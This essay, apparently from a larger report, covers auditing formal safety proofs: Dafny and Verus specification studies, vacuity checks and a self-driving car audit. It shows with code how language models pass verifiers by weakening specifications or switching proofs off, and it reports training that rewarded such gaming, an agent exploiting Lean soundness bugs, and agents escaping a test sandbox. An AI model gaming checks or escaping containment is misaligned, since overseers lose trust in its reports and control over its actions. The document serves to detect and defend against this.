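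The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Ammann says the approach suits domains with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety in. So Hatfield-Dodds's objection stands for open-ended AI. He also argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless to anyone who believed the guarantee. That argument is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. For domains with solid science, a demonstration would settle more than further argument. It would need a useful policy whose bound is far below the worst policy's bound in the same model, and real measurements that stay within what the model allows.

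## Checking specifications and proofs written by AI

When people write a specification, a vacuous proof is usually an accident. Language models now write specifications too, often together with the code and the proof, and developers tend to judge the result by whether the verifier accepts it. But the verifier only checks that the code matches the specification. If the check fails, a model can fix the code or weaken the specification, and weakening the specification is often easier. Training can make this worse, because rewarding a model for every accepted proof teaches it to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

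### Cheap ways to pass

A Dafny method carries its specification in its heading. The "requires" lines form the precondition, which limits the inputs the method may receive. The "ensures" lines form the postcondition, which the output must satisfy. An honest specification of the pump's safe policy looks like this:

```
method NextDose(level: int) returns (dose: int)
  requires 0 <= level <= 4
  ensures 0 <= dose <= 2
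  ensures level + dose - 1 <= 4
{
  dose := if level <= 3 then 2 else 1;
}
```

For every level from 0 to 4, the method returns a dose of 0, 1 or 2 that keeps the next level at 4 or below. If the body always returns 2, Dafny rejects the method, because a dose of 2 at level 4 leads to 5. The same bad body passes with an always-true postcondition:

```
method NextDose(level: int) returns (dose: int)
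  requires 0 <= level <= 4
  ensures level + dose - 1 <= 4 || level + dose - 1 > 4
{
  dose := 2;
}
```

This only requires the next level to be either at most 4 or above 4, so any dose will do. Leaving out the "ensures" lines altogether has the same effect. Another option is a precondition that no input can meet:

```
method NextDose(level: int) returns (dose: int)
  requires 5 <= level <= 4
  ensures level + dose - 1 <= 4
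{
  dose := 2;
}
```

No level is both at least 5 and at most 4, so the requirement holds by antecedent failure. Dafny would normally reject other verified code that calls this method, because the caller can't prove the precondition. But the hospital's ordinary software could call the compiled method and would get a dose of 2 every time.

A model can also leave the specification alone and switch off the proof:

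```
method {:verify false} NextDose(level: int) returns (dose: int)
  requires 0 <= level <= 4
  ensures level + dose - 1 <= 4
{
  dose := 2;
}
```

The specification is correct here, but the marker in the first line stops Dafny from checking the body against it.

A specification that is weak without being vacuous is the hardest to spot. Suppose the only postcondition is "0 <= dose <= 2". It constrains the method by ruling out a dose of 3, but it still allows a dose of 2 at level 4.

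### What a reward for acceptance does

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained language models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. In one version, a model was rewarded only for output that compiled and that Dafny accepted. The acceptance rate rose during training, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference kept falling. The model had learned to omit clauses it couldn't prove and to write trivial ones.

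They then added a reward that requires the precondition to admit every input the reference admits, and the postcondition to imply the reference's postcondition for those inputs. This stopped the decline and lowered the acceptance rate only slightly. In the pump example, the impossible precondition fails the first test and the always-true postcondition fails the second. The comparison alone would not catch a proof that is switched off, because the specification itself is correct in that case.

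The extra reward only partly solved the problem. On 300 harder programs that chain several functions together, Dafny accepted 14.0% of the largest model's answers after this training, and 7.7% had a specification at least as strong as the reference. Before the training, the figures were 8.3% and 4.7%, so both rose but a gap remained. These models were small (at most 14 billion parameters), but larger ones have the same incentive. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *claimcheck* that AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified Rust code, checks for weak specifications by trying to write a trivial program that meets the specification. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak.

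### How often specifications are empty or weak

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, split the word "verified" into three questions, which they call failure surfaces:

- Did the verifier accept the proof?
- Does the postcondition refer to the separately written specification?
- Does that specification capture what the user wanted?

They began with a published method by Li and co-workers, in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted ones had a postcondition that referred to the specification. Most had no postcondition at all. Dafny still proved some things about these programs, such as that they terminate, but not that they return the right answer.

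These figures do not mean that the model cheated in 98% of cases, because the example in Li and co-workers' prompt has no postcondition and the model followed that example. The second question also tests only form. A useful postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" fails if it doesn't name anything from the specification file, while a reference to a named condition that is always true passes.

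Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which rejects any proof that fails the second question. Of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs for simple tasks, 124 failed hidden tests, and 229 of 1,545 programs for contest problems did too. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests rather than from the specification. But correct code can also have a poor specification. Of the 1,316 contest programs that passed the tests, only 535 passed a stricter evaluation, which checked, among other things, whether the precondition was right and whether the postcondition rejected wrong outputs.

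*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four different systems on 762 tasks that required writing both specifications and proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Verus accepted 7,081 usable results, which then went through three further checks. The first looked for preconditions that no input meets and postconditions that are always true. The second ran the specification on correct and incorrect examples, and the third tried to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the accepted results passed all three.

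In *DafnyCert* (2026), Silva, Amaral and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a specification is strong only if it allows exactly one output for each valid input. To show that a specification is weak, they produce a second program that also passes Dafny and an input on which the two programs disagree. One method in their data computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition only requires the answer to be at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 passes. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

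In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested specification writing on its own. They asked six models to write Verus specifications, without code or proofs, for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces.

| Study | What the models wrote | What counts as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vempaty and colleagues, Li's method | Code, with no specification in the example | Accepted without any postcondition | 89% to 95% |
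| Vempaty and colleagues, own system | Specification, code and proof | Accepted, but the code fails hidden tests | 11% and 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Specification and proof | Accepted, but vacuous | 1.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Specification and proof | Accepted, but fails an example | 23.6% |
| Silva and colleagues, older benchmark | Specification, code and proof | Accepted, but allows several outputs | 23% |
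| Silva and colleagues, newer benchmark | Specification, code and proof | Accepted, but allows several outputs | 89% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Specification only | Fails an example | 22% to 79% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread comes from how failure is defined, since a specification can allow several outputs without being vacuous. The tasks also matter. The newer benchmark in the DafnyCert study was built by asking a model for one strong and one weak specification per problem, so a high share of weak ones was part of the design. But many specifications labelled strong were also weak, including 252 of the 359 in files with a single method. Human labels were more reliable. In the older benchmark, people had labelled 218 methods one by one, and 19 of those labelled strong were weak.

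In the Codeforces test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems. The other frontier models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and the open-source ones for 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code.

The system around the model can matter as much as the model. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o in two systems on the same tasks. In AutoVerus, originally built to prove supplied specifications, 12.6% of the postconditions GPT-4o wrote were always true. In StarVerus, built to write specifications as well, 0.4% were. AutoVerus nevertheless had the higher acceptance rate, 77.0% against 73.4%, so ranking by acceptance would have wrongly favored the system with more always-true postconditions.

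If someone else supplies the specification and the model can't edit it, the model can't weaken it, though it can still try to skip the proof. The rates in the table therefore don't apply to projects where people write the specification. But people can also write weak specifications. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier finding about IronFleet, a verified distributed system. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so other researchers could disable the code that removes duplicate requests, and the proof still went through.

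### Weak specifications outnumber vacuous ones

In the VerusEval data, 104 of the 7,081 accepted results had a vacuous specification, while 1,672 failed at least one example. Almost all the vacuous ones had an always-true postcondition, and impossible preconditions were very rare. An auditor who checked only for vacuity would therefore miss most of the faulty specifications.

The ratio of 16 to 1 somewhat overstates the difference. Some of the 1,672 failed because their preconditions excluded valid inputs, which makes them too narrow rather than too loose. The count of vacuous specifications may also be too low, because the check tests a postcondition on all inputs, including those that the precondition excludes. Suppose the pump's postcondition is "level + dose - 1 <= 4 || dose >= 1". This is always true for a level between 0 and 4, because the first half holds for a dose of 0 and the second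 half holds for any larger dose. But it is false for a level of 10 and a dose of 0, so the check does not flag it as vacuous.

The comparison with a reference flagged 3,765 results, but this count is a poor measure of how many specifications are weak. A flag means only that Verus failed to prove the two specifications equivalent, which can happen even when they are. In 1,599 cases, Verus proved that the model's specification was at least as strong as the reference. In 599 others, it proved that the reference was at least as strong as the model's specification, and these are the best candidates for weak specifications in this data.

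Many weak specifications are nearly as useless as vacuous ones. Silva and colleagues replaced the whole body of a method with default values, such as 0 for a number, and this change alone exposed about 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications. The exposed specifications are not always true, but a program that only returns default values satisfies them.

Their definition of weakness doesn't suit every safety requirement. The honest pump specification is weak by this definition because it allows a dose of 0, 1 or 2 at level 0. It should allow all three, since its purpose is to exclude overdoses, not to prescribe an exact dose. An auditor of a safety specification should check whether the second program that passes could harm the patient. For example, a pump that always gives 0 passes the honest specification but can't cause an overdose. Only the faulty specifications accept a pump that always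 gives 2.

### Fixing the specification before the proof

The simplest defence is for a person to approve the specification and for a program to check afterwards that it has not changed. DafnyCert works this way. Its validator rebuilds the file from the original source and requires everything outside a few marked regions to match byte for byte. Inside those regions, it forbids constructs that skip a proof, such as "assume", the {:verify false} marker, and lemmas without a proof. If Dafny and the validator work correctly, a bug in the program that searches for certificates can make it miss one but cannot get a false one accepted.

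This blocks all the tricks in the pump examples, because the model can't edit the "requires" and "ensures" lines or switch off the proof. It doesn't help if the approved specification is wrong. The model may also never find a proof, which may tempt an engineer to weaken the specification by hand.

### Automatic vacuity checks

When a model has to write the specification, an automatic check can at least reject empty ones. Vempaty and colleagues' check on form examines only the text, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. In an internal audit of their system, it rejected about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted. They caution that nobody has validated this figure, and that some of the rejected components may have been sound.

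DafnyCert also runs the "assert false" smoke test for contradictory assumptions before it certifies a specification as strong. Silva and colleagues concede that the solver may miss a contradiction. A 2026 paper on containment verification also requires a vacuity check of machine-written Dafny specifications. The Lean test that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement serves the same purpose.

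Chip designers also need such checks when a language model writes their security properties. LASA (2025), a system that generates these properties with language models, includes vacuity checks. A vacuity check would flag a rule about a request that no component can send, but it would miss a rule that forbids untrusted components from overwriting a secret key and still allows them to read it.

### Running a specification on good and bad examples

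A specification that only a prover can read is hard to test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore extended Verus so that it can turn a specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete cases. They use four kinds of case, which look like this for the pump:

| Case | Example | A good specification | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Level 4 | accepts it | Precondition that is too narrow or impossible |
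| Invalid input | Level −1 | rejects it | Missing input condition |
| Correct output | Dose 1 at level 4 | accepts it | Postcondition that is too strict |
| Wrong output | Dose 2 at level 4 | rejects it | Postcondition that is too weak or always true |

Their examples came from the contest's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed. Every increase in the number and variety of examples lowered the models' measured success, which suggests that even 77.8% may be too high. Agarwal and colleagues also had a language model judge the specifications by reading them, and it missed 26% of the faults that the examples caught.

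To measure what examples miss, Wang and colleagues took specifications they had proved equivalent to the reference, changed each slightly in a known direction, and ran their examples on the 943 altered versions. The examples detected 81.8% of the changes, including 334 of the 415 weakened postconditions. As expected, they detected none of the 72 strengthened postconditions, because the program still met the stronger requirement and so its correct outputs still passed.

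Some weakened versions went undetected because each bad example broke more than one requirement. In one task, the precondition required a number N to be positive and a list to have length N. Removing the first condition changed no test results, because every invalid example also had a list of the wrong length. The pump has the same problem if the only wrong output tested is a dose of 3 at level 4. The weak postcondition "0 <= dose <= 2" rejects that dose, so the test passes although the rule against overdoses is missing. A dose of 2 at level 4 breaks only the missing rule, so the weak postcondition accepts it and the test fails. Each bad example should therefore break exactly one requirement.

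A specification can also be tested with known-bad policies, which are whole programs instead of single outputs. DafnyCert automates this with the mutation tool MutDafny and found evidence against 91.9% of the weak specifications. A program that returns default values is a good first test because it takes almost no effort. But neither kind of test can show that a specification is right. Of the VerusEval results that passed every available example, only 63.2% had a specification that Verus could prove equivalent to the reference.

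### Comparing with a reference

Comparing a specification with a trusted one covers all inputs, and the direction in which the proof fails helps locate the problem. Suppose the reference for the pump has both postconditions and the model wrote only "0 <= dose <= 2". Verus could prove that the reference implies the model's version but not the reverse, so the auditor would look for a missing requirement. In a real example from the VerusEval data, a function should return a shortest list from a collection. The model's specification required the right length but not that the result be in the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9].

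The main difficulty is that the reference may be wrong too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of their 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers found a probable defect in 36 of the 61. Of those 36, 20 omitted a guarantee and 6 were vacuous. Nobody reviewed the other 701, so their defect rate is unknown.

One defective reference was for a function that returns the smallest number in a list. It did not require the result to be in the list, so a function that returned −1,000 for a list of positive numbers would have satisfied it. All 11 accepted specifications, from five models, included the missing requirement, and the comparison had flagged all of them. After the reference was repaired, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it. Agreement between several models can therefore point to a mistake in a reference, though models can also share a mistake.

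A reference specification must also be available. Benchmarks include one, but someone who asks a model to specify a new pump usually has only a description in words. If they already had a trusted formal specification, they would have little reason to ask the model for another.

### Translating the specification back into words

The remaining defence is to compare the specification with the description itself. Amster and colleagues split this task between two language models. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the description, and the other compares the translation with the description. A single model asked whether the specification matches the description may read the description's meaning into the specification.

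In one example, a method should remove the first element of a list, but its specification has an index error. In the English translation of that specification, the result contains every element except the last. The second model then had two English sentences that plainly disagreed.

They tested this on 3,234 pairs of descriptions and formal statements in four languages, including Dafny and Lean. Many of the faulty statements came from deliberately altering correct ones, so a judge could do well just by noticing signs of editing. To prevent this, they also rewrote many correct statements without changing their meaning. The verifier accepts all 182 faulty pairs in the Dafny part.

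Their score averages the share of faithful statements that the judge accepts and the share of faulty ones that it rejects. On Dafny, a single model that saw both texts scored 84.0%, and 88.9% when also given a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. The two-step method scored 93.1%. It missed 5.5% of the faulty Dafny contracts and wrongly rejected about 8% of the faithful ones.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the method missed more faults than the single model with the list (11.6% against 4.1%), which makes it worse for an auditor who cares mainly about missed faults. Separating the two steps did help, because the method caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements when the translator could see the description.

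The advantage may shrink as models improve. In a variant where the judge also saw the specification, the strongest judge did about as well in a single step, given the same list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which translating back did worse than a direct comparison. That study used statements written by models, which are closer to what an auditor would face than planted errors are. The new benchmark contains only short, individual statements, so it provides no evidence about specifications hundreds of lines long.

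A translation can be useful even without a second model, because a person can read it. A nurse who can't read Dafny could read "for any level from 0 to 4, the pump gives 0, 1 or 2 units" and ask why it doesn't mention overdoses. The nurse would need a translation of the whole specification, including the preconditions, since the impossible condition "if the level is at least 5 and at most 4" is the only sign of one of the tricks. The translation doesn't show whether the proof is genuine, so a program still has to check for constructs that skip it.

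## Auditing a safety claim about an AI system from start to finish

A self-driving car is a much harder case than the pump because it shares the road with people, whose behaviour nobody can list in full. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a guaranteed safe system, the car must meet a formal specification of safety and functionality in a given set of traffic scenarios, and a smaller core specification outside them.

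Their specification is a rulebook, a set of rules in which some outrank others. A rule can be a temporal formula, a limit on a probability or a quantity to keep low. The world model is the set of scenarios and includes models of the car's other components, other road users, the road, the weather and what the people involved want. Engineers would learn some of these models from data, and experts would write others. This is an outline, with no finished model or proof, so the audit below uses invented numbers.

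### A pedestrian missing from the design

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car approached at 45 miles per hour under software control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it can stop in about 30 metres if it brakes hard.

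Documents the NTSB released before its final report help explain the failure. According to the documents, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Streetsblog (2019) reports that the software kept switching its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which prevented it from predicting her path.

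The case shows that a professional team can leave an ordinary hazard out of a system that it drives on public roads. A modeller could easily do the same, because crossing at that place broke Arizona law and it is tempting to write a traffic law into a model as if people couldn't break it. The case involved no formal proof, so it is not evidence about how proofs fail. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, not the missing pedestrians, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

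### Running the checks on the car

Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. It reacts to a pedestrian after half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It travels 10 metres before braking and 29 while braking, so it needs 39 metres to stop. Its highest-priority rule is never to hit a pedestrian.

**Contradictions.** The auditor asks for one concrete starting scene from each scenario, then samples states from simulated drives and checks that every command leads to a next state. A command with no next state is alarming, and traffic models can easily contain such dead ends. For example, a modeller may add the assumption that two solid objects never occupy the same space. This is true, but if the specification defines a collision as an overlap, every run that leads to a collision stops just before it and drops out of the model. Sampling makes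 the check feasible today but can miss rare dead ends, so the auditor should concentrate on states just before a crash.

**Harm witnesses.** In the free-action model, the steering, brakes and accelerator may do anything. A search for any collision with a pedestrian succeeds almost immediately, because the car can run a red light and hit somebody on the crosswalk. The auditor therefore needs a separate witness for each cause of collisions in crash records. A search for "hits a person who is crossing away from a crosswalk" would find nothing in a model that represented pedestrians as the Tempe design did. Searching for these witnesses in a simulator is feasible because causing a collision doesn't require skilled driving. Listing the causes is harder, as it was for the pump. The auditor can also take recorded crashes and check that each is a possible run of the model.

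**Idle rules.** Before replacing parts of each rule for the vacuity check, the auditor can count how often the rule's condition occurs in simulation, which takes less work. If no scenario contains an ambulance, the car satisfies the rule about making way for ambulances whatever it does. The ranking of the rules can also make a rule idle, a problem the pump's specification did not have. Suppose that staying in the lane and keeping up with traffic both outrank leaving 1.5 metres beside a cyclist, and that every scenario with a cyclist has a narrow lane. The car can never obey the cyclist rule without breaking a higher one, so the rulebook may allow it to pass at 20 centimetres. The auditor can check by making the car pass that closely and seeing whether the proof fails.

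**Mutation.** The most informative mutant is the same car with its pedestrian detector switched off. Both versions obey traffic lights. The result depends on what the model lets pedestrians do:

| Pedestrians in the model | Working car | Detector switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Cross only at traffic lights, when the cars have red | passes | passes |
| Enter the road anywhere, but at least 50 metres ahead of the car | passes | fails |
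| Enter the road anywhere, at any distance | fails | fails |

The proof in the first row is not entirely vacuous, because a car that ran red lights would fail, but it provides no evidence about the detector. In the last row, no car can pass at this speed, because somebody may step out one metre ahead. Only the middle row separates the two cars, and it depends on an assumption that real pedestrians sometimes break. Each mutant needs a new proof, which can take a lot of work, so the auditor can first run many mutants in an independent simulator and give the verifier only those that crash.

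The specification has two levels, and the full rulebook applies only inside the scenarios. The car can therefore escape most of its rules by breaking the scenarios' assumptions. If the scenarios cover speeds up to 45 miles per hour, the car can leave them by accelerating to 46. The auditor searches for a run in which the car leaves the scenarios while everything else stays within them. If there is one, the specification needs a rule that the car must stay inside the scenarios.

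The Tempe crash contains a less obvious example. The system could not brake in an emergency to soften a crash, so the design relied on the operator. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, where people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. So the car's good driving can make the assumption that the operator is watching less likely to hold. A search will find this only if the model includes the operator's attention and how the car's driving affects it.

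If 1 trip in 10,000 includes a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car outside a crosswalk, a car that never brakes for such pedestrians would still avoid hitting them on at least 99.99% of its trips. A bound of one such collision in 10,000 trips is therefore vacuous. The auditor should ask for a bound on collisions per encounter and compare it with the same rate for the car without a detector. This is feasible wherever a simulator can produce encounters on demand.

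Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs. The auditor can test machine-written scenarios and rules on labelled examples. The rules must reject recorded crashes and accept ordinary drives. Running these tests takes little effort, but somebody has to label the examples.

### When the model is too rich to search

The verifier could list every level the pump can reach, but it can't list every possible state of a car. The auditor has an easier task, because a single run is enough to show that a harm witness exists. Kang and Kim describe the same advantage for attackers, who need only one working exploit.

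Their paper also proves a limit on how much AI can help with such searches. They consider a search in which a program proposes candidates, a checker tests each one, and the search gives up when its budget runs out. Any success it reports is correct. But if no algorithm can decide the underlying question for every case, the search wrongly gives up on infinitely many cases that have an answer, however good the proposer is. A better proposer only changes the order in which candidates arrive. An auditor can therefore use an AI-guided search to prove that the model allows harm, but if the search finds nothing, the model may be vacuous or the search may have been too weak.

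**Continuous states.** Positions and speeds take infinitely many values, but the auditor can still simulate one run. If the model moves in one-second steps, the car jumps 20 metres at a time and can pass through a pedestrian without overlapping them at the moments the model checks, so the collision test has to cover the whole path between steps. The auditor should also prefer a witness in which the car hits the pedestrian squarely, because a rounding error could produce one in which it barely touches them. A second program with guaranteed error limits can check the result without a traffic expert.

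A neural network simulator trained on driving videos may never have been shown a collision. It might make a pedestrian fade away as the car arrives, so that no command leads to harm. The auditor can test for this by placing the simulated car ten metres from a person at full speed and commanding it to accelerate. An automatic search may also find a false witness, such as a person who appears from nowhere. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, a realistic picture may conceal physical errors, and compressed internal states may lose information about hazards. A simulator is also better evidence when it is independent of the system under test. If the car and the simulator learned from the same videos, and nobody in those videos crosses outside a crosswalk, both will have the same gap. The auditor should therefore check the witness in a separate physics simulation or, better still, on a test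 track with a dummy.

**A learned definition of harm.** Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which a neural network recognises a human concept such as "harm". A search can easily find scenes that such a network labels as harmful but that a person may consider harmless. Missing real injuries is more dangerous, because the proof then covers only the injuries that the network recognises. The auditor should show the network recorded injuries and check that it flags them. People who did not train the network should judge both the recorded injuries and the scenes found by the search.

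A finite model may still have too many states to search them all. The auditor can instead start from a crash and work backwards, or use an optimiser to steer the model towards one. Once a witness is found, anyone can replay it with little computation, and a traffic expert can judge whether it could happen. Proving that no witness exists is much harder and usually takes an invariant, such as the pump's set of safe levels.

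### Where vacuity enters at each level of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model from 0 to 5 according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The ranking does not settle whether the model allows harm, and a claim can be empty at every level:

| Level | World model | How a claim can be empty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with the assumptions hidden in the training data | The test drives never include the hazard |
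| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read | The simulator can't produce the harm |
| 2 | A learned collection of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | The learned models and the human ones share a gap |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The experts check what is there and overlook what is missing |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | The starting conditions exclude the hazard, or the model is so coarse that the bound is 1 |
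| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification contains a condition that never holds |

A sound abstraction at level 4 has a matching step for every step that the physical laws allow, so nobody could prove the pump's false cap sound. But physics doesn't determine who is on the road. In a physically perfect model where no pedestrian is present at the start and none can enter, every car would be provably safe for pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that safety questions depend on starting conditions that physics alone can't supply. They also want the specification to require that the system stays where the physical theories are accurate. That condition belongs in the specification because the proof must then show that the system meets it.

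A level 5 proof uses no model of the world, so no one can leave a hazard out of the model. The claim must hold in every possible world, including those where the brakes fail, so it is mostly limited to the car's own behaviour. For example, a proof from the car's code could show that "whenever the software identifies a pedestrian ahead, it commands the brakes". This rule would have held during the Tempe crash, because the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The auditor still has to check that the software identifies real people in the road as pedestrians, which depends on facts about the world outside the code.

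One system can mix levels, for example with stronger models of its sensors than of the people around it. The audit then has to treat each part separately.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. On a literal reading of the scale, the bound "the probability of a collision is at most 1" reaches level 10.

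### Whether the proposals require these checks

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system does not require a vacuity check, and neither does the formal version in their appendix. A system qualifies if the verifier's result for its policy and world model lies in a permissible set, even if every other policy would also pass.

They require the model to cover all relevant future effects, which would exclude the capped pump, but they don't describe a test for this requirement. They also hope that outsiders will challenge the assumptions, and that AI systems will criticise specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications differ. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly proposes AI assistants that generate surprising examples to help people notice gaps. Such tools could well find a vacuous model, but they are meant to help the modeller, and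 a guarantee doesn't require their use. Other proposals may differ. For instance, the 2026 paper on containment verification does require a vacuity check for machine-written Dafny specifications.

The formal definition would be better if it also required the developer to name, for each hazard, at least one policy that the verifier rejects because of that hazard, under the same model and permissible set. The capped pump and the bound of 1 would both fail this condition. A system made safe by a mechanical lock would also fail, but its developer should make the claim about the lock anyway.

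### What should accompany a safety certificate

Dalrymple and colleagues want certificates that parties can check without trusting each other much. The evidence against vacuity should meet the same standard, so the developer should supply files that others can rerun as well as a summary. For the car, the certificate should include:

- **Harm witnesses.** One run for each cause of harm, in a form that others can replay, with the name of the expert who judged it realistic. The developer should also list the causes for which the search found nothing.
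- **Mutation results.** Every mutant with its outcome, including timeouts, and a note of which mutants the developers had not seen before the test.
- **The proof core.** The assumptions and model parts that the proof used. If the core omits the pedestrian detector, the proof is not evidence that the detector works.
- **The assumptions.** Each one with the person or thing that controls it, and whether the car can influence it.

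The last item takes the most judgement. Part of it might look like this:

| Assumption | Who or what controls it | Can the car influence it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians enter at least 50 metres ahead | Pedestrians | Slightly, for example by startling them | Measure how often it fails |
| The brakes deliver 7 metres per second squared | Weather, maintenance | Yes, by wearing them out | Monitor braking |
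| The software reports every person on the road within 50 metres | The developer | Yes, it is the car's own software | Test it and include its errors in the model |
| The operator takes over within two seconds | The operator and the company | Yes, by driving well for a long time | Monitor attention or remove the assumption |
| The car stays within the scenarios | Mostly the car | Yes | Make it a rule |

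A regulator can use a list like this without being able to read the proof. The third and fifth rows are warning signs on their own, because in each the developer has assumed something that the car should have to achieve.

### Four conditions that a proof depends on

A genuine proof can also mislead for reasons that have little to do with vacuity. Kang and Kim give four conditions that must hold for a proof of safety to show that the deployed system is safe. The verifier must be sound, meaning it accepts only real proofs. The underlying theory must be consistent. The mathematical definitions, including the definition of a violation, must capture what people mean. The model must include everything the deployed system can do.

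| Condition | How it could fail for the car | Would the vacuity checks notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound verifier | A bug lets the verifier accept a car that hits people in the model | Only if a mutant triggers the bug |
| Consistent theory | The basic axioms contradict each other | Only if the prover happens to derive "false" |
| Adequate definitions | "Collision" covers the front of the car but not its sides | Yes, if somebody lists side collisions as a hazard |
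| Model matches deployment | Wet roads halve the braking force | No, if the model still allows some route to each harm |

The first two conditions can fail because verifiers have bugs. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed three soundness problems in one 2026 release of the proof checker. An AI agent had used one of these problems to prove "false" in two separate ways. A second, independent checker is a better defence against such bugs than any of the vacuity checks.

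When the claim is that no run contains a violation, the auditor needs the theory only to be consistent. If the theory proved such a claim and the claim were false, some concrete run would contain a violation. The theory could prove this by calculating that run, so it would prove both the claim and its opposite. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the auditor always has to take something on trust. However, mathematicians have studied these theories for a century, and every proof in them shares the same risk.

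The fourth condition differs for each system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The environment had passed its tests, but Kang and Kim point out that the tests treated the package registry only as a way to download software. The agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim argue that a proof about the tested model would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. Such a proof need not have been vacuous, because it could have shown that every escape route in the model was blocked.

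Verified server software provides some evidence about where failures occur. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes a more reassuring passage from the study. It reports that the bugs were in the specification, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer (the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer), and that the researchers found none in the verified protocols after more than eight months of looking.

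The proofs seem to have held, and the failures fit Kang and Kim's list well. A faulty specification is an inadequate definition, and a faulty shim layer means that the model does not match the deployed system. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. Three research systems are too small a sample to show much about how often such bugs occur elsewhere. But the car probably has more room for error, because a server's shim layer mostly passes messages, while the car's equivalent includes its cameras, its brakes and the street.

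### Dickson's objections and the reply

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the guaranteed safe approach, doubts that the fourth condition can hold for powerful AI in the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his main objections and answers them. Dickson argues that any guarantee would cover only a rough, simplified picture of the world, probably for short periods. His example is the Mars lander Perseverance. Engineers verified that its onboard software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

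He also argues that a strong guarantee needs detailed data about starting conditions, which nobody can collect for something like a human body. Ammann replies that a model can allow for a range of starting conditions.

That answers the objection in principle, but it can reduce performance. Suppose a pedestrian may be standing behind any parked van and can step out 10 metres ahead. A sound proof would require the car from the audit to pass every van at about 20 miles per hour to be able to stop in time, even on a road where traffic moves at 45. Assuming instead that nobody is behind the van would let the car go faster, but that is the sort of assumption that fails in a crash. Whether the approach is practical therefore depends on how much performance people will give up in each domain, and Dickson's general argument doesn't settle that.

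Ammann's example of a good simplified model comes from a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. Ammann says this is good enough to beat most humans, but acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error limit. A robot can win games even if its model is sometimes wrong, so the example is better evidence that simplified models are useful than that they can support guarantees. Ammann suggests a monitor and backup controller as a safeguard, but these would help the car only if the error became detectable early enough for it to brake.

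Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These could confirm which software the car runs, but not that its brake pads are as good as the model assumes, so someone still has to inspect the car.

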